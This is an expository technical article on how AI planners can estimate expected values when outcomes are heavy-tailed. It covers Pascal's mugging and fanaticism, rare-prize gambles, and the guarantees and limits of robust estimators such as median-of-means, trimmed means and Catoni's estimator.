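# Robust statistics for AI planners estimating expected value with heavy-tailed outcomes

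## Why rare extreme outcomes can dominate an expected value

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their results. Many planners rank plans by expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. A large enough outcome can determine the ranking even if it is very unlikely, so the planner may give up a reliable benefit for one that will almost certainly not happen. Statisticians face a similar problem when their data contain a few enormous values. Robust statistics provides ways to estimate an average, such as the median-of-means and the trimmed mean, that limit how much those values affect the estimate. Whether a planner can use these methods depends on why the rare outcome causes trouble, and there are two quite different reasons it might.

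### Expected value and utility

The expected value, or mean, of a plan is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A coin toss that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5.

Expected value theory, as Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it, is the view that one option is better than another if and only if it has the greater expected value. Expected utility theory is more flexible. It first converts value into utility by some increasing function and then takes the average. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, writes the expected utility of a prospect X as

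EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, p(o) is the probability of o in X, and u(o) measures how preferable o is to the alternatives. If each extra unit of value adds less utility than the one before, big prizes count for less than their face value, and a utility function with a ceiling (a bounded one) stops them from counting without limit. Where utility is simply proportional to value, the two theories agree.

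One argument for maximising expected value is that, over many repetitions of a gamble, the average gain per trial is overwhelmingly likely to end up close to the expected value. Kosonen points out that this only works given assumptions about which gambles come up, and offers a counterexample. Satan offers humanity a toss of a biased coin every fifty years, about 20 million times in all. Each tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. The chance of even one heads in the whole series is one in a googolplex (10 to the power of 10^100), but a heads creates a thousand googolplex happy planets, which is enough to make every toss worth accepting in expectation. Accepting every toss therefore maximises expected value, yet it is virtually certain to turn out worse than refusing, even over the whole series. Kosonen also discusses a separate defence of expected utility, which is based on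 axioms of consistent preference and does not depend on repetition.

### How a planner estimates an expected value

A planner can seldom calculate an expected value exactly, because a plan may have far more possible futures than the planner could list, so it estimates the value by simulation. A rollout is one simulated run of a plan in the planner's model of the world, and it yields one sampled return, the total reward collected during the run. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method, which is to simulate many trajectories from the current state and choose the action with the highest average return. The paper's own planner for self-driving cars, tested on public roads around Las Vegas, uses a refinement called Monte Carlo tree search, which pools results from rollouts that begin with the same moves.

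The model can be learned rather than built by hand. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that learn a world model, which predicts what each action will lead to, and use it to simulate outcomes before they act. Their tasks range from driving to navigating websites.

Rollouts take time, so there may be few of them. In *What Makes a Good Move?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) train game-playing models by restoring a saved game state, trying each available action from it, and letting a fixed policy play on for up to ten decisions in total. They average the gain in score over four such continuations per action and turn the averages into training rewards. Four may be enough in a puzzle game where scores change in modest steps, but they would almost certainly miss an outcome that occurs once in a million runs.

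The sample mean is the average of the sampled returns. Its typical distance from the true mean depends on the variance of the returns, σ², which is the average squared distance between a return and the true mean. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. With n independent rollouts, the average squared error of the sample mean is σ²/n. The typical scale of the error, called the standard error, is therefore σ/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, warn that summarizing the error by an average can mislead, because if the error is usually small and occasionally vast, the average describes neither case. They prefer to state how close an estimate from n samples comes to the true mean in all but a small fraction δ of cases.

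### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the extreme values lie. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. In many such distributions, some moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) are not finite. The mean is the first moment, and the variance is finite only if the second moment is.

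Power laws show how this happens. In a power law, the density of values at x is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the mean is finite only if α is greater than 2, and the variance only if α is greater than 3. If α is between 2 and 3, there is a mean to estimate, but σ is infinite, so σ/√n is no guide to the error. Newman's fitted exponents suggest that this is common. They are 2.30 for the populations of US cities and 2.09 for the fortunes of the richest Americans. The exponent for the intensity of wars is 1.80, so the fitted law has no finite mean (the St. Petersburg game, an old coin-tossing puzzle, has the same property). Any finite list of wars still has an average, but it is a poor guide to the average of the next list, because occasionally a single war dominates the total.

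Even when the mean is finite, the tail may supply a large share of it. By Newman's formula, the top fraction P of values accounts for P^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the total. When α = 2.1, the top fifth of values holds about 86% of the total, and the top millionth holds about 28%. The mean is 11 times the minimum, although half of all values are less than twice the minimum. At α = 3.5, where the variance is also finite, the top millionth's share drops to about 0.03%.

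### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Pascal's mugging is the best-known example of how an improbable, extreme outcome can dominate a decision. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very fast-growing numbers; with one arrow fewer, the number is already a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Because the number takes only a few symbols to describe, a reasoner that assigns higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses will not find the threat improbable enough to offset its size. Yudkowsky worried that every decision of an AI built this way would depend on tiny differences between tiny probabilities. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. His Pascal values his wallet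 at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days at one in 10 quadrillion. The promise is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, compared with one for the wallet, so Pascal hands it over. As the mugger points out, the calculation involves no infinite quantities, so the puzzle remains even if infinite values make no sense.

Fanaticism, the general view behind Pascal's choice, is the view that any sure finite good is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite good. In Wilkinson's formulation, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite V large enough that V with probability ε (and otherwise 0) is better than v for certain. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, because any V greater than v/ε is large enough.

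Most people find fanaticism absurd, and several philosophers reject any theory that implies it. Wilkinson defends it, partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse and partly by casting doubt on the intuition against it. He notes that people handle small probabilities badly; jurors, for example, are about as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This weakens the appeal to intuition but hardly shows that the intuition is wrong in this case. Whether a planner that behaves like Bostrom's Pascal has made a mistake is therefore disputed.

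### The rare-prize gamble

We can check what each estimator does on a gamble with more manageable numbers. Suppose a planner can choose between a certain value of 1 and a rare-prize gamble, which yields 10^9 with a probability of one in a million and 0 otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 10^−6 × 10^9 = 1,000, a thousand times the value of the certain option. Its variance is about 10^12, so its standard deviation is about 10^6.

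Strictly speaking, the gamble is not heavy-tailed, because it has a largest possible outcome and so all its moments are finite. But a planner with far fewer than a million rollouts will have much the same trouble with it as with a power law, and its arithmetic is easier.

Suppose the planner runs 10,000 rollouts. The probability that the prize appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, every return is 0, so the sample mean is 0. When the prize does appear, the sample mean is at least 10^9/10,000 = 100,000, which is 100 times the true expected value of 1,000. Over many repetitions, the sample mean averages 1,000, but no single set of 10,000 rollouts can give an estimate near 1,000 because the sample mean can't fall between 0 and 100,000.

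| Rollouts | Chance that the prize appears | Smallest non-zero sample mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | nearly 100% | 10 | 100 |

Engineers who estimate the probability of rare failures know this pattern. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, observe that when the probability p is tiny, plain sampling will probably return an estimate of zero. The standard deviation of a single sample, relative to p, is √((1−p)/p), and the number of samples needed grows with the square of that ratio. They derive a sufficient sample size from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large error using only the variance. For the rare-prize gamble, that size is about two billion rollouts for an estimate within 10% of the truth with 95% confidence.

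A simulation can miss a rare event entirely unless it uses a very large sample. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) examines a structural failure with a probability of about 1.5 in 100,000, repeating an ordinary simulation 30 times at each of several sample sizes. At the small sizes, most of the estimates were exactly zero. Every repetition contained a failure only at 256,000 samples, and even there the average was fewer than four failures. More common failures also take many rollouts to observe. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000 for one robot, or one failure in about 2,800 rollouts. For much rarer events, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of unlikely language-model outputs, reports that estimating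 a one-in-a-billion probability with 10% precision takes about 10^11 rollouts.

Other methods need less computation. Importance sampling, for example, simulates the rare event more often than it would really occur and then corrects for the difference. To do this, a planner has to know roughly where the extreme outcomes lie. Lam and Meesena caution that such schemes need careful tuning to the problem and can perform very poorly without it.

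### Sampling error and a tail-dominated mean

Two separate things can go wrong when a planner faces the rare-prize gamble, even if its model has the probabilities exactly right.

One problem is sampling error, which arises when a planner estimates the mean from too few rollouts. Suppose the planner must choose between a sure payoff of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of 10^9. With 10,000 rollouts, it will take the sure 1 in 99 cases out of 100, although the gamble's expected value is a thousand times higher. If the prize is only 100,000, the gamble's true mean is 0.1 and the sure 1 is better. Yet in about 1% of cases the prize will appear in the rollouts, the sample mean will be at least 10, and the planner will wrongly take the gamble. More rollouts would fix both mistakes. A better estimator can help when the prize appears by luck, but it cannot detect a prize that never appeared. Lugosi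 and Mendelson use this kind of two-valued gamble to prove a limit on all estimators. A planner would most likely draw ten thousand zeros from either the original gamble or its mirror image, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10^9, so no calculation on those zeros can tell the two gambles apart.

The other problem, a tail-dominated mean, remains even when the estimate is exact. A planner with unlimited rollouts, or one that is told the probabilities, will calculate a mean of exactly 1,000. All of that comes from a single outcome with a probability of one in a million; without that outcome the mean would be 0. The planner takes the gamble and, 999,999 times in a million, ends up with nothing when it could have had 1. Repeating the gamble helps only slowly. An agent that accepts it 10,000 times still has only a 1% chance of ever winning, and it needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance.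 Pascal's mugging is a problem of this kind, because Pascal in Bostrom's story doesn't estimate the mean from a sample but correctly multiplies a probability by a prize.

In the rare-prize gamble, sampling error counteracts fanaticism, which here means choosing the gamble for its tiny chance of a huge prize. A planner that draws few samples usually sees no prize among them, so it avoids the gamble by accident. As it draws more samples and its estimates improve, it becomes more likely to choose the gamble.

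Robust statistics grew out of concern about sampling error. Statisticians distrusted the sample mean when data had heavy tails or outliers, so they looked for estimators that would more reliably come close to the true mean from the same data. A perfect robust estimator would therefore return 1,000 for the rare-prize gamble, and the planner would choose the gamble. Existing estimators are imperfect and limit the influence of extreme samples, so they may well return something near 0 even when the prize appears in the sample. A planner that used one would then take the sure 1. It is unclear whether that would count as a remedy for fanaticism or as an estimation error that happens to produce the answer most people prefer.

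## How the robust estimators work and what they guarantee

Suppose a planner runs ten rollouts of a plan and gets returns of 2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3 and 979. The sample mean is 100, although nine of the ten returns are 4 or less. Ten returns aren't enough to tell whether 100 is a bad estimate. If a return of 979 comes up once in ten rollouts on average, the true mean is about 100. If it comes up once in 100,000, the true mean is about 2.3, and 100 is far too high.

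Most of the estimators below give an answer between 2 and 5 for this sample, which is far too low if the 979 is a real outcome and about right if it is an error. The argument for using them is that, whatever the distribution, they will very rarely miss the true mean by a wide margin, whereas the sample mean can do so much more often. This argument doesn't depend on the 979 being an error.

### The sample mean's error and the sub-Gaussian guarantee

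Let δ be the probability of a miss that the planner will tolerate, so that 1 − δ is its confidence level. If the planner knows only that the returns have a finite standard deviation σ, the natural guarantee for the sample mean of n returns comes from Chebyshev's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

σ / √(nδ).

At δ = 0.01 this margin is 10σ/√n, and at δ = 0.0001 it is 100σ/√n. For normally distributed returns, the sample mean's margins are only 2.6σ/√n and 3.9σ/√n.

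Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proved that Chebyshev's inequality is nearly exact for some distributions. For example, returns might almost always be 0 and very occasionally +c or −c, with a probability of about δ that one such value appears in n rollouts. When one does, it moves the sample mean by c/n, or about σ/√(nδ). The rare-prize gamble behaves the same way. With 10,000 rollouts and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 100,000, which is the sample mean when the prize appears.

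The alternatives aim for a sub-Gaussian guarantee ("Gaussian" is another word for normal). An estimator μ̂ of the true mean μ has this guarantee if, for every distribution with a finite variance,

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ L σ √(log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here L is a fixed constant and log is the natural logarithm. (Authors vary a little in what they put inside the logarithm.) When δ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, this bound grows by a factor of 1.4, while Chebyshev's grows tenfold.

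A planner that compares many plans needs such small values of δ, and Catoni makes the same point about choosing among statistical models. The planner picks whichever plan looks best, so one large overestimate is enough to mislead it. To be 99% sure that none of 1,000 estimates is badly off, the simplest method is to allow each a failure probability of 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001. Chebyshev's margin is then 316σ/√n, while a sub-Gaussian margin with L = √2 is 4.8σ/√n.

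Catoni did not expect an assumption as weak as finite variance to be enough for such an improvement. He suggests that statisticians overlooked it partly because much of the theory fixes the distribution and lets n go to infinity, and the sample mean's weakness vanishes in that case. He also distinguishes his aim from that of classical robust statistics, where the analyst assumes that the data lie close to some known family of distributions and may replace the mean with another measure of the centre. Catoni estimates the mean itself, and his estimator discounts extreme samples less and less as n grows.

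### Median-of-means

To compute the median-of-means, the planner splits its n returns into k blocks of m = n/k returns each, averages each block to get Z₁, …, Z_k, and takes the median of those averages:

μ̂ = median(Z₁, …, Z_k).

With the ten returns in their original order and five blocks of two, the block means are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 491, and their median is 2.5. The 979 distorts only one block mean, so it can't make the median extreme unless other extreme returns distort more of the blocks. The estimate also depends on the arbitrary order of the data. If the blocks had been (1, 979), (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3, 4), it would have been 3.

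The tuning parameter is k, the number of blocks. With one block the estimator is the sample mean, and with n blocks it is the ordinary median. With more blocks, the estimator can withstand a larger number of extreme returns, but each block mean is noisier and, if the distribution is skewed, tends more strongly to fall on one particular side of the true mean.

The idea is several decades old, and Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof of its guarantee. A block mean has a standard error of σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses μ by more than two standard errors with probability at most 1/4. For the median to miss by that much, at least half of the block means must do so. The blocks are independent, so this is like tossing k coins, each with at most a 1/4 chance of heads, and getting heads on half of them or more. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such a count can stray from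 its expected value, gives

P(|μ̂ − μ| > 2σ/√m) ≤ e^(−k/8).

If k is 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, the right-hand side is at most δ. Substituting m = n/k gives a margin of σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n), ignoring the rounding. Each block's mean has at least a 75% chance of falling within the margin, and the chance that most blocks miss it shrinks exponentially as the number of blocks grows.

This rule calls for 37 blocks at δ = 0.01 and 74 at δ = 0.0001. The example's five blocks are too few for a useful guarantee, because the bound on the failure probability is then e^(−5/8), or 0.54. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues, 2015) gives a version of the proof that uses fewer blocks but allows each block mean a wider margin in standard errors. A block mean misses by more than 2e (about 5.4) of its standard errors with probability at most 3.4%, and the chance that at least half of k blocks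 do so is at most e^(−k). Five blocks are then enough for δ = 0.01. The final margin is about 12σ/√n, almost the same as with 37 blocks, because larger blocks have smaller standard errors.

### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean sorts the returns from smallest to largest, X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎, discards k at each end and averages the rest:

μ̂ = (X₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + X₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (n − 2k).

With k = 1, the example loses one of its 1s as well as the 979. The other eight returns add up to 20, so the estimate is 2.5.

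Statisticians have used trimming for decades, often removing a fixed percentage of the data. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) mentions a 1977 comparison on real datasets in which trimming 10% at each end was often among the best methods. A fixed percentage is risky for a planner because, when returns are skewed, 10% trimming settles on the mean of the middle 80% rather than the expected value, however many rollouts the planner runs.

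Oliveira and colleagues instead trim a fixed number of returns, k, from each end, where k is log(4/δ) rounded up. This is six returns at δ = 0.01 and 11 at δ = 0.0001, whether the planner has run a hundred rollouts or a million. (The δ = 0.01 case needs at least 82 rollouts.) They prove that the trimmed mean then has a sub-Gaussian guarantee for every distribution with a finite variance.

The proof for the trimmed mean treats chance and bias separately. Given the k-th smallest and k-th largest returns, the ones between them are independent draws from a bounded distribution, so no single one can shift their average far. Cutting off the ends introduces bias. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, outcomes with total probability p can shift the mean by at most σ√p. Trimming removes a share of about log(1/δ)/n, so the bias is at most of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n), the same order as the error the guarantee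 already allows. That error bound scales with σ, however, which can be many times larger than the mean.

The constants in this general bound are large. At δ = 0.01 it guarantees an error below about 46σ/√n, which is worse than Chebyshev's bound for the sample mean, and at δ = 0.0001 the figure is about 57σ/√n. Oliveira and colleagues prove a much tighter bound, (1 + √(2 log(4/δ)))σ/√n, for distributions with a bounded moment of some order above 2. But if the planner can bound only the fourth moment, the theorem doesn't apply until n passes 1.5 billion. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are often pessimistic, because they hold for the worst distribution in a very broad class.

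### Truncated and Winsorised means

Trimming always removes something, even from a sample with no extreme values. The truncated mean instead sets a threshold B, replaces every return beyond it by zero and divides by the full n:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ · 1{|Xᵢ| ≤ B},

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With B = 10, the nine small returns add up to 21 and the estimate is 2.1.

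*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012), a paper on repeated choices between uncertain options, shows how to set the threshold. The method requires an upper bound u on the average squared return, E[X²]. The threshold for the i-th return is then √(u·i/log(1/δ)), so it rises as data accumulate. With u = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the threshold for the tenth return is about 466, and the estimator would still discard the 979. Discarding returns beyond a threshold B biases the estimate by at most u/B, so a lower threshold allows more bias, while a higher one lets in more noise. The formula balances the two, keeping the error in each direction within 4√(u log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

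Because the truncation is centred on zero, adding the same constant to every return may not shift the estimate by that constant. If we add 100 to each of the ten returns, every one of them exceeds 10 and the estimate drops to 0. Bubeck and colleagues point out that such a shift may change which option the algorithm picks, even though the best option stays the same. A planner could first subtract from each return a rough estimate of the mean, obtained from separate rollouts.

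The Winsorised mean keeps the extreme returns but pulls them in to the nearest cut-off. For a lower cut-off a and an upper cut-off b,

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ min(max(Xᵢ, a), b).

Clipping the returns in the example at 10 gives a mean of (21 + 10)/10 = 3.1. The 979 still counts as a high return, but the planner would get the same estimate if that return were 11 or a billion.

Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that takes its cut-offs from the data. They present it as a variant of the trimmed mean, although it clips extreme returns rather than removing them. The planner splits its rollouts into two halves of n each. In one half it finds the returns that lie a fraction ε = 16 log(8/δ)/(3n) from the bottom and from the top, and it clips the other half at those values. With 10,000 rollouts and δ = 0.01, the cut-offs are roughly the 36th smallest and 36th largest of 5,000 returns. The error is then at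 most 9σ√(log(8/δ)/n). Using separate halves keeps the clipped returns from influencing the cut-offs, which simplifies the proof but leaves only half the data for the estimate.

### Catoni's estimator

The sample mean is the value y at which the deviations Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator replaces each deviation by a function of it that grows much more slowly, and solves

Σ ψ((Xᵢ − y)/T) = 0

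for y. The scale T determines which deviations count as large. One of Catoni's choices for ψ is

ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0.

Near zero this is almost the same as x. Further out it flattens: ψ(1) is 0.92, ψ(10) is 4.1 and ψ(1,000) is only 13.1.

For the ten returns and T = 1, the solution is y ≈ 4.2, where the 979 contributes about +13.1 and the nine other returns together contribute about −13.1. This estimate is higher than those from the other methods, and slightly higher than any of the nine ordinary returns, because this ψ has no upper limit. Catoni also allows a version of ψ that stays at ±log 2 once a deviation exceeds T. With T = 1, that version gives an estimate of exactly 2.5. The two 1s contribute −log 2 each, the 4 and the 979 contribute +log 2 each, and the contributions of the 2s and 3s cancel out.

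The choice of T matters a great deal. With the version that has no ceiling, T = 10 gives an estimate of 12.7 and T = 100 gives 47.7, and as T grows further the estimate approaches 100. Catoni derives T from the variance. The value that gives the best bound is approximately

T = σ √(n / (2 log(1/δ))),

and if the planner doesn't want to fix δ, it can use T = σ√(n/2) for a somewhat weaker guarantee. The standard deviation of the ten returns themselves is 293, which makes T about 655 under the simpler rule and gives an estimate of 89. If σ really is 293, that is reasonable, because 979 is then only three standard deviations above 100. If σ is really about 1, the planner has let the unusual return decide how much weight unusual returns should get.

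The logarithms in ψ are there for the proof. For the sample mean, the standard way to prove an exponentially small failure probability is to bound the average of e^X, which may be infinite for heavy-tailed returns. But e^ψ(x) is never more than 1 + x + x²/2, and the average of that depends only on the mean and the variance. From there, Markov's inequality shows that at a point slightly above μ the sum in Catoni's equation is negative with high probability, so the solution must lie below that point. The same argument works from the other side. To leading order, the distance between μ and these points is

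σ²/(2T) + T log(1/δ)/n.

The term σ²/(2T) is the error from flattening the deviations and shrinks as T grows, while T log(1/δ)/n allows for sampling error and grows with T. The T given above makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n).

*Beyond Catoni* (Gupta, Hopkins and Price, 2024) describes T as the threshold for being an outlier. If all deviations were far smaller than T, the sample mean would be accurate. Deviations far larger than T are so rare that the number in a sample is too unreliable to use. With 10,000 rollouts and δ = 0.01, T is about 33σ, so all but the most extreme returns count almost in full. The paper also analyses a simpler variant that doesn't require solving an equation. It computes a median-of-means estimate μ₀ from a small part of the data, then adds to μ₀ the average of T·ψ((Xᵢ − μ₀)/T) over the rest.

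### Constants and required inputs

The table shows the guaranteed margins for large n, in units of σ/√n, so smaller numbers are better.

| Estimator | Margin at δ = 0.01 | Margin at δ = 0.0001 | Inputs besides δ | Ten-return estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, any finite variance | 10 | 100 | none | 100 |
| Median-of-means | 12.1 | 17.2 | none | 2.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.7 | 56.7 | none | 2.5 |
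| Truncated mean, if μ = 0 and u = σ² | 9.2 | 12.6 | bound on E[X²] | 2.1 |
| Winsorised mean, split sample | 32.9 | 42.8 | none | 3.1 |
| Catoni's estimator | 3.3 | 4.5 | variance, or an upper bound on it | 2.5 or 4.2 (T = 1) |
| Sample mean, normal returns | 2.6 | 3.9 | none | – |

At δ = 0.01, only Catoni's estimator has a proven bound clearly better than Chebyshev's. The bounds for the others become clearly better only at smaller δ. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because Chebyshev's bound is nearly tight for the worst-case distribution, while the large constants for trimming and clipping probably come more from the proof methods than from the estimators themselves.

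These estimators can also be less precise than the sample mean when the returns are well behaved. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result that the variance of the median-of-means approaches π/2 times that of the sample mean if the third moment is finite and the number of blocks grows slowly enough. A planner would then need about 57% more rollouts for the same precision. Gupta and colleagues think such losses of precision are one reason robust estimators are not used much in practice.

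Catoni's estimator avoids most of that loss but requires knowing the variance. An upper bound on σ also works, but the margin is then proportional to that bound, so a planner that overstates σ tenfold gets a margin ten times as wide. If the planner knows nothing about the variance, Catoni suggests a procedure due to Lepski, which computes a confidence interval for each of a series of assumed variances and takes the midpoint of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones.

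Lee and Valiant's estimator, from *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ* (2020), keeps the same constant without requiring the variance to be known. For any distribution with a finite variance, its margin is σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n), up to a factor that tends to 1. Van Parys and Zwart (2026) note in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* that this factor is guaranteed to approach 1 only as n and 1/δ both grow, with n growing much faster than log(1/δ). Catoni's bound, by contrast, is explicit for every n above 2 log(1/δ).

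For some time, the older methods' one remaining advantage was their proven guarantees in harsher settings. *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* (Lee, Mckelvie and colleagues, 2025) then proved that Lee and Valiant's estimator also copes with contamination, where an adversary alters some of the samples, and has the best possible order of error when the variance is infinite. A planner that knows only that its returns may be heavy-tailed could reasonably start with this estimator, or with the median-of-means if simplicity matters more than the constant in the error bound.

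### Limits on every estimator

Other estimators can't improve much on these margins. Devroye and colleagues derive the limit from the two mirror-image gambles in the previous section. One pays c with probability p, the other pays −c with probability p, and both otherwise pay 0. Suppose we choose p so that n rollouts are all zeros with probability δ. Any estimate based on those zeros misses at least one of the two true means, pc and −pc, by pc or more, and pc is at least σ√(log(1/δ)/n). No estimator can therefore guarantee a smaller margin for all distributions with standard deviation σ. At δ = 0.01, this limit is 2.1σ/√n.

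Catoni gets a higher limit from normal distributions. Even a planner that knows its returns are normal with standard deviation σ can't do better than the sample mean, whose margin is close to σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) for small δ. So √2 is the smallest possible value of L, and both Catoni's estimator and Lee and Valiant's essentially reach it.

Van Parys and Zwart approach the problem from the other direction. Instead of fixing δ and asking for the smallest margin, they fix a margin Δ and ask how small the failure probability can be. This is often the more natural question for a planner, which may want to know how many rollouts it needs to tell two plans apart. They treat the choice of ψ as an optimisation problem, and find that the best functions lie between two logarithmic curves like those that Catoni had simply proposed. When the variance is at most σ², the resulting estimator errs by more than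 Δ in either direction with probability at most

(1 + Δ²/σ²)^(−n/2)

for each direction, and no estimator has a failure probability that falls at a faster exponential rate. To get within 0.1σ of the mean with 99% confidence, about 1,070 rollouts are enough. For 99.99% confidence the number is about 2,000. Chebyshev's inequality, applied to the sample mean, calls for 10,000 and 1,000,000. The cost is that the planner must know the bound on the variance and build Δ into the estimator.

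### Choosing the confidence level in advance

For every estimator so far with a sub-Gaussian guarantee, the planner sets the number of blocks, the amount of trimming or the scale according to δ. Changing δ therefore changes the estimate from the same rollouts and may reverse the ranking of two plans with similar values. A single estimate that satisfied the sub-Gaussian bound for all values of δ at once would be more convenient.

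Devroye and colleagues prove that no such estimator exists if the planner knows only that the variance is finite. Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified proof that uses Poisson distributions, which describe counts of rare events. In one version of the example, one source produces one event on average over n rollouts and another produces c events, where c is much larger than 1. If a sample contains exactly c events, how they are spread over the rollouts does not help identify the source. To be accurate for the busier source at a moderate confidence level, the estimator must return roughly c/n. But the quieter source also occasionally produces c events, and the same estimate is then far too high. This happens with probability greater than a very small δ, so an estimator tuned for that δ would have to return a lower value, which would be too low for the busier source.

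Devroye and colleagues overcome this obstacle with estimators that work for a wide range of δ if the planner knows the variance to within a constant factor, if the distribution is symmetric, or if a moment of order above 2 is suitably bounded. Their general method starts with a very wide confidence interval, for a tiny δ, and adds narrower ones for larger δ as long as all the intervals still share a point. The estimate is the midpoint of the overlap. Even with these estimators, δ can't fall below roughly e^(−Cn) for n rollouts, where the constant C depends on L. This limit hardly restricts a planner with thousands of rollouts.

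### Infinite variance

When σ is infinite, all the margins above are infinite too, but a planner can still estimate the mean if the returns have a finite moment of some order q between 1 and 2. Let M be the average of |X − μ|^q. Bubeck and colleagues show that the median-of-means then has an error of order

M^(1/q) · (log(1/δ)/n)^((q−1)/q).

The proof is almost the same as before. Each block mean still lands within a certain distance of μ with fixed probability, and a majority of the blocks do so with very high probability, but for q < 2 that distance shrinks more slowly as the blocks grow. The error falls with the square root of the number of rollouts at q = 2 but only with the cube root at q = 1.5, where halving the error takes eight times as many rollouts instead of four.

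Halving the error takes far more samples when the tails are as heavy as those Newman measured. A power law with exponent α has finite moments only of orders below α − 1. Halving the error takes about 20 times as many samples for US city populations, which have an exponent of 2.30, and about 4,400 times as many for the largest American fortunes, which have an exponent of 2.09.

Devroye and colleagues again use the mirror-image gambles to prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Van Parys and Zwart have since identified the best constant in the limit of high confidence, which earlier estimators of Catoni's type already achieved. The sample mean has the same dependence on n, so the advantage of robust methods lies in their dependence on δ. At q = 1.5 and δ = 0.0001, Bubeck and colleagues' bound for the sample mean contains a factor of (1/δ)^(2/3), or 464,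 while the corresponding factor for the median-of-means is log(1/δ)^(1/3), or 2.1.

Here too, the median-of-means has a practical advantage: the planner doesn't need to know q or M. Truncation in its original form needs both, and so do the optimised versions of Catoni's estimator. Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, show how to remove that requirement by using a separate block of data to set the truncation threshold. They mainly study regression but extend the method to means.

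All these rates describe the worst distribution in a class, and a planner might hope to do better on the one it actually faces. Dang, Lee and colleagues, in *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, show how far that is possible. They take any distribution with a finite mean μ and cut off its most distant outcomes, up to a total probability of 0.45 log(1/δ)/n. With 10,000 rollouts and δ = 0.01, that is about two parts in 10,000. If μ* and σ* are the mean and standard deviation of what remains, the achievable error is, up to a constant factor,

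|μ − μ*| + σ* √(4.5 log(1/δ)/n).

The median-of-means attains this error. No estimator can do much better without doing worse on another distribution that has a different mean but whose samples the planner can't reliably tell apart from the original's. If the distant outcomes account for most of the variance but hardly affect the mean, the error is far smaller than the sub-Gaussian bound. In the rare-prize gamble, |μ − μ*| is 1,000, the gamble's entire expected value.

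## Bias when a rare outcome carries most of the value

The sub-Gaussian guarantee limits a planner's error to a multiple of σ. This is useful when σ is not much larger than the mean, but in the rare-prize gamble σ is a thousand times the mean. An estimate of 0 can therefore satisfy the guarantee while leaving out the gamble's entire expected value.

### How many rollouts the guarantee needs

Suppose a plan yields a prize V with a small probability p, and otherwise 0. Its mean is pV and its standard deviation is about V√p. If we leave out the constant L, the guaranteed margin of error is

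V √(p log(1/δ)/n).

This is larger than pV, the prize's whole contribution to the mean, until n reaches

log(1/δ)/p.

Before constants are included, the rare-prize gamble at δ = 0.01 needs about 4.6 million rollouts. An estimator with constant L multiplies that number by L². Catoni's estimator needs about 9 million rollouts, median-of-means 147 million, and the trimmed mean, by its general bound, about 2 billion. Chebyshev's inequality gives 100 million for the plain sample mean, so median-of-means has no proven advantage over it at this confidence level. At δ = 0.0001 median-of-means does have a proven advantage, because its bound is 295 million rollouts and the sample mean's is 10 billion.

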